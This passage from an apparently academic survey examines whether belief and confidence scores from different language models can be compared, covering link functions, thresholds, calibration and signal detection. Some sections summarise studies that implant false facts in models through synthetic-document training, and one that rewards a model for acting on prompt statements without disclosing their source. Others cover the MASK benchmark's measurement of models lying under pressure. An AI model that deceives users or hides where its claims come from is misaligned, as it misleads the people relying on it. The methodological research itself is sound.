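Here $\xi$ is the unobserved quantity, $g$ is the group, and $F$ is the probability of a score of $x$ or lower. For beliefs, the equation means that two models with equally strong beliefs have the same chance of producing any given score, whatever their families. This is stricter than requiring equal expected scores. Two models with the same average score for a given belief would still fail this condition if one gave noisier replies.

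To test for invariance, psychologists usually assume that each answer depends on the unobserved quantity in a straight line. If each group can have its own line, the answer to question $i$ in group $g$ is

$$X_i = \alpha_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,\xi + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

The loading $\lambda_{ig}$ is how much the answer rises when $\xi$ rises by one unit. The intercept $\alpha_{ig}$ is the expected answer when $\xi$ is zero, and $\varepsilon_{ig}$ is noise. Each higher level of invariance requires more of these parameters to be equal across families.

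| Level | What the groups must share | What a researcher can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which underlying quantity | Whether the questions have the same structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Sizes of differences and changes |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Levels, such as which group scores higher on $\xi$ |

Suppose Model X has an intercept of 60 and a loading of 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Model Y has an intercept of 50 and the same loading. A 10-point rise means a one-unit rise in $\xi$ in both models, so changes in score are comparable, but a score of 70 means that $\xi$ is 1 in Model X and 2 in Model Y, so the scores themselves are not. If Model Y's loading were 20, a 10-point rise in its score would mean a rise of only half a unit, and changes wouldn't be comparable either. A fourth level, strict invariance, also requires equal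 noise.

Researchers estimate the loadings from how the answers to different questions vary together. Because $\xi$ has no unit of its own, loadings twice as large in Model Y as in Model X would produce the same pattern of answers as beliefs that varied twice as much. Factor analysis can therefore detect a question that behaves differently from the others, but not a distortion that affects all of them in the same way, such as a family's tendency to overstate every belief.

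### A link function for each family

For scores between 0 and 1, a straight line makes more sense on the log-odds scale. A simple link function for family $f$ is

$$\text{logit}(\text{score}) = a_f + b_f\,\text{logit}(\text{belief})$$

The parameter $a_f$ shifts all the scores and $b_f$ stretches them, as in the examples of how post-training changes logits. Metric invariance corresponds to two families having the same $b_f$, and scalar invariance to their having the same $a_f$ as well. The score equals the belief if $a_f = 0$ and $b_f = 1$.

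Let Model X have $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and let Model Y have $a = 0$ and $b = 2$. The table shows their scores when they hold the same beliefs.

| Belief of both models | Score of Model X | Score of Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Model X seems more convinced of the first proposition and Model Y of the second. Researchers who used only easy questions would reach the opposite conclusion to those who used only hard ones.

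Real link functions may not be this smooth. Rounding to multiples of five turns the curve into steps, and saturation flattens the top.

### Which of two changes is larger

Studies of belief change often report how far each model moved. Suppose two models read the same evidence and their scores equal their beliefs.

| | Before | After | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
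| Model X | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Model Y | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Model X's probability rose from 0.90 to 0.95 and Model Y's from 0.50 to 0.60, so Model Y moved twice as far in probability, but Model X moved further in log-odds. Both descriptions are correct. The expected value of a ticket that pays a dollar if the proposition is true rises by 5 cents under Model X's probabilities and 10 cents under Model Y's. But Model X's odds rose from 9 to 19, a factor of 2.1, while Model Y's rose from 1 to 1.5, a factor of 1.5. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that measures its strength, so Model X's update implies stronger evidence.

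When the link functions are unknown, log-odds have the further advantage that the shift $a$ cancels when a researcher subtracts the first score from the second, which leaves $b$ times the change in belief. But the stretch $b$ can still differ between models. If $b$ is 2 for Model X and 1 for Model Y, the real changes in belief are 0.37 and 0.41, so Model Y moved further even though its score changed less. The stretch cancels only in a ratio of two changes within one model. If the expert report moved Model X three times as far as the newspaper article did, a researcher can compare that ratio with the same ratio for Model Y, provided that the straight-line link is right.

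Some claims don't depend on any formula. They survive every rescaling that keeps a model's scores in the same order, even if each model has its own:

- whether a model's belief in a particular proposition rose or fell
- which of two propositions a model believes more strongly
- whether two models rank a list of propositions in the same order.

This list does not include which model moved further or which model holds the stronger belief. Even whether an average rises or falls can depend on whether scores are expressed as probabilities or log-odds. If a model's score for one proposition rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and its score for another falls from 0.95 to 0.90, its average probability rises by 2.5 percentage points, but its average log-odds fall by 0.17.

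A researcher can claim more if she has reason to think both models share a link function, even an unknown one. The higher score then means the stronger belief. A move from 0.50 to 0.95 is also larger than a move from 0.60 to 0.90 on any scale, because the first range contains the second. The moves in the table don't overlap, so their order by size depends on the scale.

### Evidence from personality questionnaires

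Most attempts to test invariance in language models concern personality scores, not beliefs, and most compare models with people. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item questionnaire designed to measure five personality traits. Each model answered as 100 personas. The researchers then checked whether the items grouped into those five traits, using a fit index for which 0.95 or more is acceptable. The models' values were between 0.24 and 0.58.

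Human answers can also fail this test, reaching only 0.71 on a similar questionnaire. Human answers to the 60-item questionnaire fit acceptably, or nearly so, once the statistical model also includes subscales and a general tendency to agree. Fitting that version to the language models' answers produced no solution for any set. Without an acceptable fit within each group, the researchers could not compare loadings and intercepts, and they left comparisons such as Llama with GPT to future work.

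In their other experiment, which bears more directly on differences between models, the models often agreed both with statements such as "I am extraverted" and with their opposites on a 50-item questionnaire. Sühr and colleagues scored each item from 1 to 5, with higher scores indicating more of the trait, and subtracted the average for the reversed items from the average for the others. The difference was close to zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

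A tendency to agree with questionnaire items raises the intercepts. If it affects ordinary and reversed items equally, it adds 0.3 points to GPT-4's score on an ordinary item and 0.75 to Llama 2's. A questionnaire without reversed items would then place the two models 0.45 points apart even if their traits were identical. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by the same amount, so the problem also arises within a family.

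Sühr and colleagues (2026) look at one item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, its standardised loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained 6%. They conclude that the item cannot measure the personality of language models.

The loading may also be low because the 100 runs, which all came from GPT-4 with the same prompts, varied less in open-mindedness than the people did. Restricted range lowers standardised loadings just as it lowers correlations. If the runs varied about a third as much as people do, an item that worked well would show the same drop. This estimate uses the formula applied earlier to Qwen's correlations and ignores the other four traits. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is open to dispute.

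Their argument about comparing models is separate from this experiment. MMLU contains 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. A developer who fine-tuned a model on legal texts could raise its total score considerably, but it would be absurd to say that the model's general intelligence had increased. Since developers fine-tune their models on different data, researchers have to show invariance between models rather than assume it.

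### Whether full invariance is too demanding

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, studied models that simulate particular people. They prompted the models with information about each survey respondent and had them predict that person's answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire. They tested whether the items formed the same groups in the simulated and real answers, and whether each item's network loading (how closely it was tied to the rest of its group) was the same in both.

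Gemma 4 31B's grouping matched the human one under all seven kinds of prompt, but Qwen 3.5 Plus's matched it under only one. No model reached metric invariance with people under any kind of prompt, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. On a second questionnaire, fewer than half of the 60 items did. The models' groupings agreed more with each other when the prompts contained richer information about the person. Invariance can therefore depend on the prompt as well as on the models.

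Zhang and Ma didn't test for equal intercepts (scalar invariance) or equal noise (strict invariance). The simulated answers varied much less than the human ones. Zhang and Ma argue that this automatically makes intercepts and noise unequal, so both kinds of invariance would fail for reasons that have little to do with what the questionnaire measures.

That argument treats two kinds of compression as one. The simulated people may differ less in personality than the real ones. Their answers would then vary less, but the loadings, intercepts and noise could all be the same, and a properly specified test would not fail. Alternatively, the model may compress its answers towards the middle, so that an answer rises by 0.3 points where a person's would rise by 0.6. This is a real failure of metric invariance, and it would mislead anyone who compared the scores. Compression can also affect network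 loadings, because they are standardised. But the simulated answers often had stronger loadings than the human ones, which a narrower range of personalities would not explain.

Sühr and colleagues call measurement invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. That is too strong if they mean invariance under Meredith's full definition. Comparing average levels doesn't require equal noise, and checking whether a belief rose or fell requires only that the expected score increases with the belief. It makes more sense to require the level of invariance that a particular claim depends on.

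Some researchers aim only for a stable ranking of models. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, measured cultural values rather than beliefs in 20 models. They report that the ranking held across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found political questionnaire scores much less stable. When they switched from English to Spanish or French, four or five of the ten pairwise rankings of their five models reversed, although some of these models had scored close together.

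The two results are compatible. Changing the language preserves a ranking if it shifts every model's score by a similar amount, and alters the ranking if some scores shift much more than others. But even a stable ranking doesn't establish invariance between the models. If Model X has a consistent tendency to choose the first option, that tendency will raise or lower its score in every language and at every temperature, and this constant error helps keep the ranking stable.

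### Anchor items

To detect a distortion that affects all of a family's scores, a researcher needs some propositions for which she already knows the right degree of belief. Survey researchers use a similar technique when respondents interpret the same rating scale differently. They ask everyone to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary people, called anchoring vignettes, and then interpret each respondent's self-rating by comparing it with that respondent's vignette ratings.

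For beliefs, the anchors could be propositions with known chances. For example, the researcher could tell each model that someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 80 red balls and 20 blue ones, then ask how likely the ball is to be red. She could repeat this with other proportions. The table, which uses invented numbers, also includes the two models' answers for the Canberra proposition.

| | Model X | Model Y |
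|---|---|---|
| Known chance of 50% | 82 | 50 |
| Known chance of 80% | 95 | 80 |
| Known chance of 90% | 98 | 90 |
| "Canberra has more inhabitants than Hobart" | 95 | 80 |

Model X and Model Y each give the Canberra proposition the same number that the model itself gives a chance of 80%. The anchors suggest that both models believe the proposition to the same degree, even though their reports differ by 15 points. This comparison assumes only that a stronger belief always gets a higher number, so it doesn't require the straight-line formula.

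With more anchors, the researcher can fit $a$ and $b$ for each model and test whether one shared pair of values predicts both models' scores about as well as separate pairs do. To conclude that it does, she has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and show that the real difference is smaller. Finding no significant difference doesn't show this, because a test with few anchors could miss a large difference.

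The method assumes that every model has the belief the anchor is supposed to produce. This is reasonable for a bag of balls if the model can follow the description. The method also assumes that a model reports its belief about the bag in the same way as its belief about Canberra. This second assumption is much less secure, because the model can calculate the chance of drawing a red ball from numbers in the prompt but has to recall the population of Canberra. A model could copy "80" from the prompt and still report 95 for every city it recognizes. The anchors would then give $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and the correction would change nothing.

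Models sometimes copy a number from the prompt. Zhang and Ma gave their simulated respondents a classic problem that describes a person and states the share of engineers in the person's group, either 30 or 70 percent. Two DeepSeek models and Qwen 2.5 Max often just returned the stated share.

Anchors that require recall avoid copying but weaken the other assumption. A researcher could ask what share of births are boys, or what share of winter days in a given city have rain. Models may have learned different figures, so a difference in scores could reflect a difference in belief. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can control what models learn in ways they can't with people. For example, researchers could train every model on the same records of an invented town where it rains on 80% of winter days, then ask about rain there without giving the figure. Even then, some models might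 learn the frequency better than others.

Anchors are also less useful for logit-based scores. As Wagner and Abend's coin example suggests, a model trained to give its best guess may put nearly all its probability on "True" for any chance above 50%. The researcher could tell from the anchors that the score is saturated, but she couldn't convert it back into a belief.

The number of models sets another limit. Anchors can show that two particular models use different scales, but a claim about families needs several models from each. Suppose that $a$ varies between the models of a family with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and that the researcher tests $m$ models from each of two families. The difference between the family averages has a standard error of

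$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\tau^2}{m}}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ and three models per family, the standard error is 0.41, however many anchors she uses. The families would have to differ by at least 0.8 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn a score of 0.50 into 0.69, for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Adding models that share their pre-training reduces the error less than the formula implies. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from very few pre-trained models.

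### Implanted facts

Studies that change a model's beliefs on purpose have the advantage of comparing the model with itself. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, including one that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They used three methods: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit of the model's weights, and training on about 40,000 synthetic documents in which the fact was true.

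They then measured "belief depth", which has three parts. Generality is whether the model uses the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Robustness is whether the fact survives challenges. The third part is whether the model represents the fact internally in the same way as true statements. For the first two parts, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The score is the share of unambiguous answers that fitted the false fact.

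This share isn't a degree of belief, because a score of 80% could come from a model that thinks the fact is probably true, or from one that treats it as certain in four contexts out of five and as false in the fifth. Slocum and colleagues found a case of the second kind. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This looks like a failure of configural structure, since the two tests don't seem to reflect a single belief.

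The study's best-supported comparison is between prompting and document training within Llama. Both methods made the model use the false facts in related tasks. When a second model argued against the facts, the prompted model often stopped affirming them, while the trained model mostly continued to affirm them unless they contradicted basic knowledge. The questions, the judge and the original weights were the same for both methods, so differences between families can't explain the result.

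Training can still change how often a model answers. When asked open-ended questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, the original model refused about 50% of the time and the trained model about 20%. The scores exclude refusals, so if 60% of the original model's answers fitted the false version, for example, that would be only 30% of all its replies.

Slocum and colleagues also implanted six facts in Qwen3 32B to see whether longer reasoning would weaken them. The facts and tests differed from those in the main experiment, so the results don't show whether Llama or Qwen takes on false beliefs more readily.

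A later study shows how a score can rise without a matching rise in belief. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as true. Their "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on the statement without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts absent from the training, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts.

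The original model often went along with the statement, but it almost always said where the statement came from, and responses that did so counted as failures. Its low rate therefore partly reflects a habit of citing sources. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the statement without citing the prompt, which raised the rate on some tests. They warn that a measure is harder to trust once a model has been trained against it. The training may have changed $a$ in the link function instead of the belief.

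The reported trends are similar for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. This similarity is in the direction of the trends, which rescaling the scores would not change. A difference in belief rates between these models would be harder to interpret, because the models may differ in how readily they cite the prompt.

### Beliefs that change as context accumulates

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after a long task. In one experiment, models from different families debated moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests, so the scores mostly concern values and policies rather than factual beliefs. The researchers used three measures: a choice between two opposing statements, a rating of agreement from 0 to 100, and an action such as selecting a tool. A change in the rating counts as positive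 when it moves away from the model's original side. The table shows the results after the debates.

| | Changed its choice | Average movement of rating | Changed its action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 29.2 points | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 18.0 points | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 19.1 points | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4% | 13.4 points | 17.8% |

GPT-5 ranks first on all three measures, but the order of DeepSeek and Claude depends on the measure. DeepSeek changed its choice far more often than Claude, but Claude's ratings moved slightly further and its actions changed much more often. It would be misleading to call either model's beliefs more changeable without naming the measure.

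Differences in starting points could produce such a reversal. A model that rates its agreement at 55 changes sides if it drops by 6 points, while one that starts at 90 has to drop by more than 40. The share of changed choices therefore depends on both how far a model moved and how close to the middle it started. Random variation also raises this share, because a model with no settled view will sometimes choose differently when asked again. Asking each model twice with nothing in between would give a baseline to subtract.

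The models also debated different opponents. Each faced only models from other families, so DeepSeek may have had more persuasive opponents than Claude. The reading experiment was more even, because the models read texts from the same collection before answering 51 political questions. Grok 4 changed its choice most often, on 27.2% of questions, compared with 13.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini's actions changed more than Grok's (25.6% against 23.3%). GPT-5-mini judged which side the actions supported, which could introduce further bias if it judged some families' actions more accurately than others.

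GPT-5 changed its choices more often than Claude after debates, but less often after reading (13.5% for GPT-5 and 18.4% for Claude). Geng and colleagues infer that GPT-5 is more sensitive to explicit persuasion and Claude to long exposure. If GPT-5 exaggerated every change, it should have changed its choices more often in both experiments, so the reversal counts against that explanation. But the debates and the readings covered different questions, and GPT-5 may have started closer to the middle on the moral questions.

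Comparisons within a model avoid most of these problems. Geng and colleagues had another model try to persuade GPT-5 and Claude over two to ten rounds. Both models' stated beliefs changed early, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. This supports a claim about the order in which the two measures respond in each model, even if GPT-5's scale doesn't match Claude's.

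## When one probability threshold can serve several models

Researchers often use a score threshold to decide whether a model believes a proposition, for example by counting any score above 0.9 as belief. A study can then report that Model X believes 400 of 1,000 propositions and Model Y believes 250. But if the two models have different link functions, the same threshold corresponds to a different degree of belief in each.

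### The belief behind a threshold

With the link function $\text{logit}(\text{score}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(\text{belief})$, a model's score reaches the threshold $t$ when its belief is

$$\text{belief}^* = \text{logit}^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(t) - a}{b}\right)$$

| Shift $a$ | Stretch $b$ | Belief at $t = 0.5$ | Belief at $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
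| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.77 |

For $t = 0.9$, the log-odds are 2.20. Dividing by 3 gives 0.73, which corresponds to a belief of 0.68. If the first two models' beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the same 1,000 propositions, the rule would count 100 beliefs for the first model and about 325 for the second, even if the two models agreed about every proposition.

Stretching alone doesn't matter at a threshold of 0.5, because a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, which stay at zero whatever the factor. But a shift of $a = 1$ makes the rule count a proposition as believed when the model's degree of belief in it is only 27%.

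A shared threshold doesn't need full scalar invariance, only link functions that agree at that threshold. The last two models in the table agree at 0.82, which both reach at a belief of 0.62. But a researcher can't find this point without knowing $a$ and $b$ for each model. (Smolin and Wilder's fitted thresholds describe a different step, from belief to decision.)

### Calibration as a defence of fixed thresholds

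Calibration arguably solves the problem. If two models are calibrated on the same propositions, 90% of the propositions that each model scores at 0.9 are true, so 0.9 seems to mean the same thing in both.

A threshold of 0.9 means the same thing about accuracy for any two calibrated models, but the number of propositions that reach it can still be very different. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 propositions are true. Model X gives every proposition a score of 0.6. Model Y gives 0.95 to 500 propositions, of which 475 are true, and 0.25 to the other 500, of which 125 are true. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but 500 propositions reach the threshold with Model Y and none do with Model X.

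If the scores equal the models' beliefs, the threshold has correctly measured a real difference between the models. But Model X's scores could also come from recalibration. The model might have originally reported 95 for every proposition, and the researcher would then have replaced each 95 with 0.6, the share of propositions that were true. All 1,000 propositions would pass the threshold before recalibration and none would pass afterwards, although the model's beliefs had not changed.

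Recalibration therefore corrects errors in belief as well as errors in reporting. If Model X really was nearly certain of every proposition, the recalibrated 0.6 is a better estimate of how likely a proposition is to be true than the original 95, but a worse measure of the model's beliefs.

Calibration also holds only for the mix of items the researcher used. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to both easy propositions, 98% of which are true, and hard ones, 66% of which are true. With three easy propositions for each hard one, 90% are true overall and the score is calibrated. With equal numbers, only 82% are true. Researchers also need known answers to check calibration, so they can't check it for many interesting propositions, such as forecasts.

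### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, the source of Dai and Wang's efficiency measure, also separates how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case from how readily they say yes. For beliefs, a hit is a true proposition whose score exceeds the threshold, and a false alarm is a false proposition whose score does. If $H$ and $F$ are the shares of true and false propositions that pass, sensitivity $d'$ and criterion $c$ are

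$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

These formulas assume that the scores of true and false propositions follow normal distributions with equal spread, if necessary after an order-preserving rescaling. A positive $c$ indicates a bias toward answering no.

Suppose that, under a shared threshold, Model X counts as believing 84% of true propositions and 50% of false ones, while Model Y counts as believing 50% and 16%. Both have a $d'$ of 1, and with equal numbers of true and false propositions, both classify 67% correctly. But $c$ is −0.5 for Model X and +0.5 for Model Y, and X counts as having twice as many beliefs. We can't tell from $d'$ and $c$ whether X reports higher numbers or is more credulous, because either would lower $c$.

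Another difficulty is that $c$ is relative to the midpoint between the two kinds of item in a particular test, so it can't be compared across tests. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built a common scale to avoid this. They studied decisions to act, not beliefs, in 44 open models from fifteen families. Each question describes a situation, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a tool, such as a humidifier, is wise. A fixed rule computes how much closer the tool brings the room to normal. The humidifier scores +2 in the very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted the share of yes answers to this evidence score $u$:

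$$P(\text{yes} \mid u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(u - \tau)}}$$

The slope $k$ measures sensitivity. The criterion $\tau$ is the level of evidence at which the fitted share reaches one half, and its correct value is zero for every model.

Of the 21 models tested without reasoning that had a well-determined criterion, 18 answered "yes" too rarely. Two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral Small had criteria of opposite sign, +2.18 and −1.10, so a threshold that suits one release may not suit the next. Dong and colleagues also reversed the question, asking for example whether using the tool was a mistake. In 4 of 16 models (three from Qwen3.5 and one GLM), a bias toward the word "No" explained most of the apparent caution. A similar bias toward "True" or "False" would change the shift $a$ in a belief measure based on those words.

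The exact values of $\tau$ are less certain than their signs. The models responded to whether the evidence was positive but hardly to its size, and 9 of the 21 answered yes less than half the time at every level of evidence, so their $\tau$ comes from extending the fitted curve.

Prompts can move the criterion too. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Medium three tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing. Some prompts warned that one answer carried a high risk. The warning gave no information about which answer was right, but in every task GPT-5's criterion was below −0.6 when one answer was risky and above 0.6 when the other was. The other two models' criteria mostly moved in the same direction, though some shifts were not statistically significant.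 *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to refusals, and its title states the main result.

When a model's sensitivity is below zero, no threshold can help. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a pilot in which four commercial models judged whether people or AI systems had written German chat messages. No model correctly labelled more than 16% of the AI messages under any prompt. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still separated the two kinds, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, so a different threshold would have identified more of the AI messages. GPT-5.4 mini's ratings had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.34, so they tended to rank the messages the wrong way round.

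Laubrock's main experiments compared six open base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training lowered the $d'$ of the authorship judgements by an average of 0.34, but it improved judgements about whether negated statements were true. Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from AI. An ideal observer would shift its log-odds by the same amount as the stated log-odds changed. Base models shifted by less, and most post-trained models by more. If the models accepted the stated share, this result suggests that they differ in the stretch $b$, which would put their scores on different scales. Another possible explanation is that they gave the stated share too little or too much weight.

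Sensitivity estimates depend on marking answers correctly. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), Cacioli measured confidence by the length-normalised likelihood of a model's own answers to trivia questions. Cacioli concluded that Mistral 7B discriminated better than Llama 3 8B, based on a version of $d'$ that allows for unequal spread (1.97 against 1.39), although Llama had the higher AUROC (0.773 against 0.713). Cacioli later found, in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), that the automatic scorer missed correct answers inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With corrected labels, Llama had both the higher $d'$ (1.35 against 1.12) and the higher AUROC (0.833 against 0.792). Automatic scoring errors can therefore make a family that writes longer answers seem more or less sensitive than it is.

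### Scores that jump at the threshold

The normal curves of signal detection theory are smooth, but many verbal scores take only a few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3 32B how confident it was in classifying short texts as positive or negative. Its scores took eight different values, and more than half were exactly 0.95. Changing the threshold from "at least 0.95" to "more than 0.95" would therefore reclassify more than half of the answers.

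Someone who wants at least 98% accuracy among the accepted answers faces a similar jump. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers gives 97.9% accuracy. The next available threshold rejects 39.7% and gives 98.7%.

The share of replies that pass a threshold jumps at different places in different models, because models differ in which numbers they report most often. In Dai and Wang's data, changing "at least 90" to "more than 90" would remove 36% of Llama 4 Maverick's replies, while the same change at 95 would remove 42% of GPT-5.2's. In saturated models, like the seven small ones in Cacioli's earlier study, nearly all replies pass a threshold of 0.9.

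Sparse scores also distort studies of belief change. If a model rounds to the nearest five points, a rise in belief from 0.92 to 0.93 moves its report from 90 to 95. If a report of at least 95 counts as a belief, evidence that had this effect on 200 propositions would appear to create 200 new beliefs. A larger rise, from 0.93 to 0.97, would appear to create none, because the report would stay at 95.

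Merdjanovska and colleagues propose averaging the digits the model could have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This gave 630 distinct scores instead of eight, and rejecting 28.1% of answers was enough to reach 98% accuracy. The method needs token probabilities, so a researcher who applied it only to open models would again be comparing two different measures.

### One threshold in 51 languages

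A study across languages shows that a threshold can work unequally even when calibration looks similar. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. The models chose the user's intention from 59 options, and their interfaces returned a probability for each. A request passed if the top probability was at least 0.9. These scores measure the models' confidence in their own answers.

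OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna correctly recognised the same request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively. Only the English version passed the threshold. Among requests that a model answered correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the model.

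For GPT-6 Luna, the share of all requests that passed (the coverage) was 59% in English and 27% in Javanese. Its ECE in other languages was within 1.8 points of its English ECE, and the differences were not statistically significant. A researcher who checked only the ECE would have missed the gap in coverage.

Lower accuracy outside English explains only part of the gap. When Yao and colleagues reweighted every language to 75% correct answers, English coverage was still 6.9 to 9.0 points above the average of the other languages. They also gave each language its own threshold, chosen so that 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong. English then led in coverage by 17.3 to 18.9 points on new requests. The models' scores evidently separate right answers from wrong ones better in English, so adjusting the threshold cannot equalize coverage at the same error rate.

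Languages are only an analogy for model families, because the same weights process every language. Translating the requests into English also almost closed the gap at the 0.9 threshold, and one model can't be translated into another. But the study also compares model families directly, since its three models came from different developers. In English, their ECEs were similar (4.0%, 3.6% and 3.8%), but their coverage was 59%, 75% and 78%. GPT-6 Luna, which had the lowest coverage, was also less accurate (78% against 88% for the others), which would explain some of the difference. But even among its correct English answers, only 72% passed the threshold, compared with 82% and 85% for the other two models.

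### How the MASK benchmark decides that a model holds a belief

A threshold can also be hidden in a rule that uses no probabilities. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test whether models lie under pressure, so they first establish what each model believes. They ask about a proposition three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions. Another language model judges which version of the proposition each reply supports. If the replies conflict or show no knowledge, the tested model is classed as having "no belief". Otherwise, a statement under pressure that contradicts the belief counts as a lie.

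Requiring a model's repeated answers to agree sets an implicit probability threshold. Suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time. Three independent answers agree with probability $0.7^3 + 0.3^3 = 0.37$. If post-training multiplies the log-odds by 3, the model says "yes" 93% of the time, and three answers agree with probability 0.80. At temperature 0 they nearly always agree, even if the model only slightly prefers "yes". Two families with equal beliefs could therefore meet this requirement at very different rates.

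Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a British reimplementation of the benchmark, offers a tolerant rule and a strict rule for accepting beliefs. The tolerant rule, which matches the original code, can accept a belief when one of the three direct replies is unclear, whereas the strict rule rejects it. The strict rule would therefore reject more beliefs from a model family that hedges often.

The main results count items without a belief as non-lies, so a model can look honest because it has few consistent beliefs. The table shows percentages for four of the models that Ren and colleagues tested. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

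| Model | Lied | Honest | Neither | Lies among lies and honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 13.9 | 73.0 | 48.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 47.6 | 25.8 | 35.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0 | 21.6 | 50.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 21.8 | 33.7 | 67.1 |

By the main measure (first column), the small Llama model lies on 13.1% of items, about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 26.6%. Counting only items where the model either lied or was honest (last column), Llama lies more often, at 48.5% against Claude's 35.8%. The second measure leaves out "neither" items, which include both missing beliefs and evasive answers, and an evasive model may well have a belief that it avoids stating. Each model's rate of lying on items where it has a belief is therefore somewhere between its two figures. These ranges overlap, so the figures don't show which model lies more about what it believes.

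Ren and colleagues also report a version that drops items on which a model has no belief. Larger models still tended to be less honest, but the correlation was weaker. This version divides by a different number of items for each model. The mix of items probably differs too, since a small model is most likely to have consistent beliefs about well-known facts. Comparing two models only on items where both have a belief would give them the same mix, but the result would apply only to those items, and each additional model would shrink the set.

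Excluding the same items for every model causes no such problem. For 274 of the 1,000 public items, the prompt supplies the facts and there is no separate belief question. Inspect Evals counted these items against accuracy by default until April 2026. That lowered every model's accuracy by the same factor and did not change their ranking, although it makes older and newer scores hard to compare.

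### Alternatives to one fixed threshold

Each way of avoiding a common threshold replaces the assumption of equal link functions with another one.

| Method | What it assumes | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate each model, then use one threshold | Known answers for similar items, and beliefs that are themselves calibrated | Overconfident beliefs |
| Matched quantiles | Both models believe the same share of the propositions | Which model believes more of them |
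| Threshold sweep | Equal link functions, with only the choice of $t$ in doubt | Whether a gap comes from belief or reporting |
| Threshold-free statistic, such as AUROC | Known answers, and scores that preserve the order of beliefs | How strong the beliefs are |

Calibrating each model, or fitting a threshold for each to meet a target error rate, takes more labelled items than one might expect. When Yao and colleagues fitted thresholds for 5% error on 500 requests per language, about half of the thresholds gave error rates above 5% on new requests. They also tried a stricter procedure that keeps the true error rate below 5% with 90% confidence. With 500 labelled requests, it found a usable threshold in 87% and 78% of cases for two of the models, but in only 18% for GPT-6 Luna.

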